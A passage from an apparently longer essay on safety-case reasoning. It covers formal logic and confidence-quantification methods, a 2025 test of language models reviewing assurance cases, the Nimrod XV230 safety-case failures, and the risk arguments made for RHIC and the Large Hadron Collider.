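- The argument is deductive. An argument in plain English can meet this condition.

An argument can be formal in one of these senses and not in the others. The pump argument with D added, for instance, is deductive but contains no symbols. Evidence for one kind of formality does not support the others. For example, a tool that stops engineers from drawing arrows between the wrong boxes does not check whether their reasoning is valid.

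Graydon searched four digital libraries for formal safety and security arguments. When a search returned very many results, he looked at the first 60. He chose 72 papers based on their titles and abstracts, and kept 20 after reading all 72 in full. He worked alone and did not claim to have found every proposal.

None of the 20 papers offered substantial evidence that formalising an argument helps, or even that it would solve a problem engineers have. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence. Only Rushby's clearly acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis for experiments to test.

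One paper did try to show there was a problem to solve, by citing the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found. Graydon went through the same 45 and concluded that none was strictly a formal fallacy, meaning one visible in the argument's form alone. An example is "if the pump is faulty, the alarm sounds; the alarm is sounding; so the pump is faulty". The conclusion doesn't follow, since something else could have set off the alarm, and any argument of this form has the same flaw, whatever its subject.

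A program can also accept an argument that any reader would reject. Graydon wrote such an argument in the programming language Prolog about a fictional business, the Desert Bank. Its premises were that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and Prolog derived from them that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The argument used "bank" in two senses, but the program treated both as the same symbol.

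Formalising an argument may also make it unreadable to managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, who need to understand why a system is safe when they change or run it. If formal logic leads them to make more mistakes than the checker prevents, it makes the system less safe. Graydon adds that experts cannot review only the premises and leave the rest to a machine. For example, a measured running time may look fine on its own but be useless in an argument about a program that other tasks can interrupt.

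Despite Graydon's recount, logic might still have helped with some of the 45 fallacies. The airspace study concluded that the whole airspace is safe because each region is safe. A checker would have rejected this until somebody added a premise such as "if each region is safe, the whole airspace is safe", and a reviewer might then have asked about handovers between regions. But an author could add that premise without thinking about it. The two human readers also both spotted the airspace fallacies without formal logic, and this was the only kind of fallacy on which they agreed completely.

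Experiments are needed to find out whether making such premises explicit helps reviewers. Graydon suggested counting the formal fallacies that people miss, timing reviews with and without machine checking, and testing how well engineers and managers understand arguments in each form.

### Putting a number on confidence

Even a valid argument leaves doubts about its premises, so some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each claim depends on the probabilities of the claims connected to it. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which measure uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one took weighted averages.

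Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine of the 12 methods. Of the other three, two had no reproducible worked example in their papers, and the third had an example that did not lend itself to a counterexample.

One counterexample uses a Bayesian network with which Zhao and colleagues had assessed an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input was the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the kind of premise missing from the pump argument. Graydon and Holloway changed only that input.

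| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should have little confidence in the conclusion, but the method still gives 86 per cent. If c is the confidence that the list is complete, all three results fit the formula

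P(safe) = 0.9c + 0.864(1 − c)

The network in effect gives the system a 90 per cent chance of being safe if the list of hazards is complete and 86.4 per cent if it is not, which implies that a missing hazard is almost harmless. A logic checker would not accept the conclusion without the premise that the list is complete.

Another counterexample, to a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, involved 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with very poor evidence, the support for the overall claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. This changed neither the system nor the evidence, but the support dropped to 0.079.

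There was little evidence for the 12 methods. Researchers had tested the accuracy of one in an experiment with 31 master's students, but they had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. For another, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might do well on average and still fail in extreme cases, but they argue that its proponents have to show this. Until then, they see no justification for using any of the methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

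### Logic first and numbers second

John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher in London, have since developed a method called Assurance 2.0. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three stages. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for defeaters, and each one must be answered or accepted as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. They estimate probabilities only after completing the first two stages.

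The method still requires sound logic, as Rushby does, but makes some concessions to human readers. Authors usually write claims in a restricted form of ordinary language. Each step can have a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the step is valid, such as that a list is complete. A premise like D therefore has its own place in the diagram, where a reviewer can challenge it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend two ways of calculating confidence in a conclusion that they once used, which were to multiply the confidence in the supporting claims or, more cautiously, to add up the doubts about them. They dropped both for general use because large arguments always came out with very low figures. Suppose an argument needs 100 claims to be true and an assessor is 99 per cent confident in each. Multiplying gives 37 per cent confidence in the conclusion, while adding the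 doubts gives 100 per cent doubt, and so no confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method takes account of why a step has several supporting claims. If two different kinds of test address the same worry, together they can justify more confidence than either does alone. If the claims cover separate hazards, a failure in any one of them can make the conclusion false. Bloomfield and Rushby say the method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That removes some known faults, but it does not show that the resulting probabilities are accurate, because they still start from assessors' subjective estimates.

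The two sides also disagree about whether numbers help decision makers. Graydon and Holloway warn that people can trust a precise figure more than they should. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the seals. But words can also mislead, as they did before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant.

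In practice they differ less than they appear to. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, assessors should use the probabilities to find the weak parts of an argument, compare arguments and assess the remaining risks, but not to make overall decisions.

### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can read a safety case written in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate it into logic first. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested four of them: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed four published assurance cases on four criteria, such as whether the argument was easy to follow and stood up to criticism. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

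Each review included a score from 1, for a case with no errors, to 5, for one full of them. The average scores were fairly similar, ranging from 2.5 to 3.75, but the models hardly agreed on individual scores. The researchers measured agreement for each criterion and type of prompt using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 12 values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative. These figures are imprecise because there were only four cases, but they show no sign that the models were applying a common standard.

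Some of the comments were useful. One of the four cases, for a patient-controlled infusion pump, included the goal that "overinfusion" is mitigated but gave no support for it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Like free flow in the earlier pump example, this was an undeveloped goal, which is one of the easier defects to find because the gap is visible in the diagram.

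The models also made things up, such as references to parts of a safety case that did not exist. They sometimes missed duplicated labels when asked to list them all. An assessor on the research team found the reviews much more informative when the prompt included step-by-step instructions. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to check and refine what the models write. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

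The experiment could not measure what share of the defects the models found, because the researchers had no complete list of the defects in each case. The 2006 study has the same problem, because nobody knew how many fallacies both readers had missed.

Interest in automating this work is growing anyway. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) cite a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap as one reason they looked for "any science behind the buzz". Other researchers have focused on defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers judging the defeaters that language models write, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers describing and managing defeaters.

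Rushby's thought experiment suggests a better test for both people and models. Researchers could take a safety case that experts consider sound, plant a known number of faults in it and count how many each reviewer finds. They could also include unaltered cases to see how often reviewers report faults that are not there. The planted faults should include both missing and false premises, because a logic checker can help find only the missing ones.

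## The Nimrod safety case and its open hazards

Greenwell and colleagues found that reviewers can miss fallacies even when they read a safety argument closely. The independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, approved the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. About 18 months after the work ended, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died.

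### The fire in the dry bay

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting coalition forces in southern Afghanistan. According to the defence secretary's statement in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007), the crew received a fire warning about 90 seconds after taking on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker in flight. They tried to reach Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that had no automatic extinguishers and that the crew could not reach.

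A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry had photographs and recording equipment but almost no wreckage. It concluded that the fire probably started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank that should stay free of fuel. The cross-feed duct, a partly exposed pipe carrying engine air at about 400 degrees, ran through this bay.

The Board thought the fuel was equally likely to have come from a leaking pipe coupling or from an overflow during refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led a government review of the wider causes, had new evidence pointing to an overflow. On his account, a valve further forward released surplus fuel, which ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into the bay. The valve and the duct were both working as designed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* therefore states that it is at least as likely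 as not that nothing on the aircraft failed.

The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning system that kept hot air in the duct throughout a flight. It added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989.

### Three organisations and one handover

Rules introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's had started in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report, in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations took part:

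- BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases.
- The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, part of the Ministry of Defence, was the customer and carried out the third phase.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, reports that when BAE handed over the work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control. It had also left 30 per cent "Unclassified", with no level of risk assigned. A hazard could have both labels, so between 40 and 70 per cent had at least one. For many of these hazards, BAE made only a vague recommendation for further work.

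Haddon-Cave found that BAE had given the customer and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the task was complete, and had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The customer could have discovered the problem anyway, because the gaps were in the reports BAE delivered. But the project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off reports that its staff had not read.

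### What happened to hazard H73

BAE left hazard H73, the fire risk from the cross-feed duct, open and unclassified. The project team then had to classify the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the hazard assessment had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Haddon-Cave later described the safety case as entirely outsourced, but the ministry's own staff decided the rating for H73.

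The assessment relied on a description of the aircraft that was wrong in several ways, which the Military Aviation Authority lists in its manual.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
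| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air ducts cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. Forty Nimrods flying continuously would log about 350,000 hours a year. At the claimed rate, the whole fleet would have had roughly one leak every three years. Even if the rate applied to each coupling separately, 30 leaks a year would require more than 80 couplings on every aircraft and continuous flight by the whole fleet.

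The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss in Scotland could have corrected most of the table, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

The safety case also missed the danger from the overflow valve, although crews and engineers knew from experience that fuel could escape from it during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. FlightGlobal reported that flight testing had also identified the risk. This gap was worse than an open hazard because nobody reading the list could have seen it. Proper work on H73 might still have made up for the omission, since insulating the duct or shutting off its hot air would have reduced the danger from spilt fuel wherever it came from.

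In November 2004, after the handover meetings but before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

### The findings and the contractor's response

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work on it would have prevented the loss. In the summary, he criticises three managers at BAE, three members of the project team, two people at QinetiQ and two former chiefs of defence logistics.

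He also blamed pressure on the ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the defence logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with fewer people and fewer usable aircraft. Officials dismissed the warning as "emotive comment". Baber told the review that he felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed a level of supervision above him.

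In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised unreservedly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that the company also argued that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. Two weeks later its chairman, Dick Olver, rejected the review's conclusions after a public lecture, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by CAAT, a group that campaigns against the arms trade.

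The Nimrod safety case credited the aircraft with a fire suppression system that did not exist. BAE was right that some doubt will remain about the cause of XV230's loss, because investigators never had the wreckage, but the error was serious whatever the cause.

The RAF kept flying its other Nimrods but stopped refuelling them in the air, according to the Ministry of Defence. A coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP, the legal test for how far to reduce a risk. He saw no need for an urgent warning during his own review.

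### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to all three organisations' assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case only had to document what everybody already knew.

A system's long record of working well can be good evidence that it will continue to do so. Applying four critical questions to this argument shows how weak it was for the Nimrod.

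- Was the record really good? The RAF had already lost Nimrods to bird strikes, a stall and a fire that followed mechanical and electrical failures. None of these accidents began in the dry bay, but the fleet had a long history of fuel leaks.
- Had the aircraft and its use stayed the same? British Aerospace had modified it twice in ways that mattered, its parts had aged, and the RAF was using it much more heavily because of Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.
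- Would anyone have noticed a growing danger? The ministry did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures.
- Was the record long enough? The permanent refuelling equipment had been in service for only about 15 years at the handover.

Under the rule for failure-free tests, 15 years without a fatal fire shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the Nimrod fleet's average rate was below 3 in 15 years, or one every five years. Even this assumes that the aircraft and its use did not change. An airworthiness engineer could not call a fatal fire every five years tolerable, and the fire on XV230 came in about the seventeenth year.

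### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

People who believe an aircraft is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their belief and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, who had recommended the fault tree analysis at Darlington, thinks safety cases make this bias worse because their authors have to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*.

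In a discussion called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. She thought that without a way to counter this bias, evaluating each argument individually would be less effective than using detailed rules based on past experience. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) also reports research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

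The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied to the same list, asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf do not suffer from the bias "in spades". One possible answer, which supports Leveson, is that these engineers mostly check designs against detailed rules and so have less room to choose reassuring evidence.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write a safety case after finishing the design.

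Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, written for the debate after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regulations, so a useful comparison would need similar operations with and without safety cases.

The Nimrod safety case is good evidence for part of Leveson's argument. Its errors about the extinguishers, the insulation and the leaks all made the aircraft seem safer than it was, as her theory predicts. But confirmation bias cannot explain why QinetiQ approved reports that it had not read. Detailed rules would not have prevented that, because someone still has to check whether an aircraft complies with them.

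Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind people that they exist to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted the armed forces to write short, readable ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also agreed with researchers at the University of York that authors should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. Others, including a participant in the mailing-list discussion, put more weight on strong adversarial review, in which reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe.

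The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness regulator, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses "safety case", which it defines as a case that a system "is safe". The authority also found that safety cases were too often just collections of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim.

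### A recorded gap and an owned one

BAE did record H73 as open, so the safety case was in one sense honest about it, just as a drug pump's safety case is when it marks a goal as undeveloped. But recording a gap doesn't reduce the risk, and it can hide the gap if the next reader only checks that a record exists. Tim Kelly of York warned in 2008 that a diagram may claim all identified hazards are acceptably controlled and cite the hazard log as evidence, when the log itself contains unresolved problems.

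H73 was unfinished work because engineers already had the means to investigate it. The project team could have treated it as a residual doubt only after assessing the risk using correct facts about the aircraft and openly accepting it. The "Tolerable" rating did not meet this requirement because it was based on incorrect facts. If the team could not assess the risk yet, it needed to make someone responsible for doing so, set a date, and restrict flying in the meantime. The Canadian regulator did something similar at Darlington when it banned changes to the software and set a deadline for Ontario Hydro's plan to replace it.

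The Ministry of Defence's current procedure has a section on removing caveats from a safety case. Work to remove the caveat on hazard H73 could have begun with an inspection of the dry bay, where an engineer would have found exposed hot ducting and no fire suppression system.

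## The Large Hadron Collider and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

An engineer could have checked the Nimrod safety case by looking inside the aircraft. Physicists have occasionally had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, and nobody can check that by running the experiment. Their arguments were far more careful than the Nimrod safety case, but any argument may contain a mistake, and even a small chance of one may matter when the Earth is at stake.

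### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the air. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led theory on the American bomb project, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test.

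Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it when electrons give off radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the gain, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. Even so, the loss was greater at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above 100 billion degrees, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain. But even a perfectly efficient fission bomb would have needed more than a thousand tonnes of fuel to heat enough air to that temperature.

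The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started". But the report also acknowledges that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than the calculation allowed for. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

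The 1946 report gave no probability of disaster, but one was later linked to it. In a 1959 magazine article, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above 3 in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the report that could have produced such a figure. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

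### Collisions that have already happened

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some theorists speculated that it might create microscopic black holes, and critics feared that one could swallow the Earth.

CERN's management commissioned a safety review before the LHC started. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) began with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth. Some hit the atmosphere at least as violently as protons collide in the LHC. From the measured rate, Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² such cosmic rays have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has been through the equivalent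 of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, which is much bigger, has been through about a billion.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Two protons in the LHC meet head-on, so a heavy new particle may emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray instead hits a proton that is almost at rest, so whatever comes out keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. Cosmic rays might therefore have been producing dangerous objects that passed harmlessly through the Earth for billions of years.

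Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this objection by granting the critics a series of unlikely assumptions:

1. Space has extra dimensions that make gravity strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce black holes. Under Einstein's theory alone, it cannot produce any.
2. The black holes do not evaporate. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate energy, and one this small should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists broadly accept this, but no experiment has directly observed it.
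3. The black holes lose their electric charge. Most would start with one, because they would form from charged quarks. Electric forces would slow a charged black hole until it stopped inside the Earth or, if it was too heavy for that, inside the Sun. Both have survived, so charged black holes must be harmless.

A stable, neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, so their survival doesn't show that such black holes are harmless. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how quickly one would grow if the LHC made it and it became trapped in the Earth. The growth rate depends on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would still be tiny when the Sun reached the end of its life.

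For longer distances, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with roughly the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. A white dwarf of the right kind is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, far older than they could be if this happened. This rules out distances above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two calculations overlap and together cover every distance. They assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

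Neutron stars are much denser and looked like even better evidence. But as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains, their strong magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the LHC's. Giddings and Mangano found two ways around this. A cosmic ray could hit a companion star and make a neutral black hole, which would pass through the field into the neutron star. Neutrinos, which have no charge, could also get through. However, nobody had yet measured enough of the neutrinos this second argument needed, and Giddings and Mangano declined to treat it as certain.

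White dwarfs can have strong magnetic fields too, so only some of them count as evidence. Giddings and Mangano listed suitable ones, including WD2159-754, which is about 2.5 billion years old and 1.17 times as heavy as the Sun. They noted that another method had produced a lower estimate of its mass.

| Step in the argument | Calculation or assumption about the world |
|---|---|
| Cosmic rays have repeated the LHC's collisions many times | Calculation, assuming that today's measured rate is typical of the past |
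| Microscopic black holes evaporate | Assumption about the world, with strong theoretical support |
| The Earth or the Sun would stop charged black holes | Calculation from well-tested physics |
| A black hole in the Earth would grow too slowly if gravity returns to normal within 20 nanometres | Calculation, based on a model of gravity in extra dimensions |
| Cosmic rays would make enough black holes on white dwarfs | Calculation, with a worst-case assumption about what cosmic rays are made of |
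| Suitable white dwarfs are as old, heavy and weakly magnetic as they appear | Assumption about the world, based on telescope observations |

### How small a risk is small enough?

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no number. Physicists had given numbers in 1999, when they reviewed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The main fear was of strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert every atomic nucleus they touched into more of the same. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that Brookhaven's panel considered such a catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory. The panel also calculated upper limits on the risk from the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon. A second group, at CERN, calculated limits from how often stars explode.

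Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought these limits were far too weak to be reassuring on their own. The CERN group's main limit on the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years was 2 in 100 million. With a world population of about 6 billion, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad.

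Some of the physicists had also misread their own results. The CERN group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But the limit on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over that period and so would allow the near-certain destruction of the Earth. The Brookhaven panel first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the claim after Kent objected, but Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

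Kent stressed that an upper limit is different from an estimate of the risk, which is zero if current theory is right. In a note added in 2015, he pointed out that the Brookhaven limits were weaker than they appeared. They assumed a risk at which one dangerous strangelet would be expected to have formed on the Moon so far, but at that risk the Moon would still have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The rule for failure-free tests of reactor software uses three expected failures, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. By that standard, the limits should have been three times higher.

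Kent based his acceptable level of risk on British nuclear waste policy, which aims to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below about 1 in a million. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. People at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser "asteroid test", under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance of extinction by asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one. He conceded that his figure left out the benefits of the research, which might include a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives.

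Even if people agreed on a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, it would be useful only if someone could show that an experiment meets it, and that requires extraordinary confidence in the safety argument.

### The probability that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is right. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

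P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but a decision maker needs P(X), the overall chance of disaster, which includes the case where the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does.

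- If the argument is sound, it contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about 1 in a billion.
- If the argument is flawed, it contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 1 in 10 million.

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure. In their example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both of the reader's estimates, which makes the total about 1 in a million.

Making the calculated risk smaller would hardly change the total risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. If that figure replaces 1 in a billion in the example, the total is still about 1 in 10 million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed.

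#### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a database of medical research, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws may be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But physics may be more reliable than medicine, and a paper about the end of the world attracts unusually careful readers.

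People still make simple mistakes when the stakes are high. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1 to 2 per cent of doses are wrong, even though the staff know that an error could kill someone.

To make the estimate less crude, Ord and colleagues divided an argument into theory, model and calculation, and gave examples of errors in each. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers at Los Alamos understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on incomplete theory, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.

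If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough, the chance that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

With 99.9 per cent confidence in each of the argument's three parts, there is still about a 3 in 1,000 chance that at least one is flawed. Each extra step in an argument adds another chance of error. The CERN group's strangelet argument had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would also give about a 3 in 1,000 chance of a flaw somewhere.

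That argument did turn out to be flawed. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for a selection effect: people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. If collisions destroyed most planets, the inhabitants of a surviving planet would see the same history as ours.

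#### What if the argument is wrong?

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea of its value, so they asked how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC. With a population of 6.5 billion, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a further argument.

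This is the weakest part of their case against relying on the LHC report. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the strangelet argument, they found a lower limit than the original, less than 1 in a trillion per year. A physicist who already thought black holes from the LHC absurdly unlikely would still think so after finding an error in one calculation. If P(X|not A) in the example above is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000, the stated risk needs no correction. There is no known way to determine which figure is right, so this step remains open.

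Ord and colleagues' formula is still useful in practice because it shows decision makers which number to ask about. They also answered several objections to it.

- *Uncertainty could lower the risk as well as raise it.* That is true in general, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher.
- *The same reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil.* Nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out.
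- *Their own argument might be flawed.* They agreed. But if a report gives 1 in a billion, their method gives 1 in a million and there is only a 10 per cent chance that their method is right, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million.

The reply about the pencil is less convincing for the LHC, because the critics did describe a way for it to cause a disaster, though only by assuming that well-supported physics was wrong. If describing a mechanism is enough to block a project, anyone can block one by inventing a mechanism. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that writers on existential risk call this problem "Pascal's mugging". It adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

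### What a second argument adds

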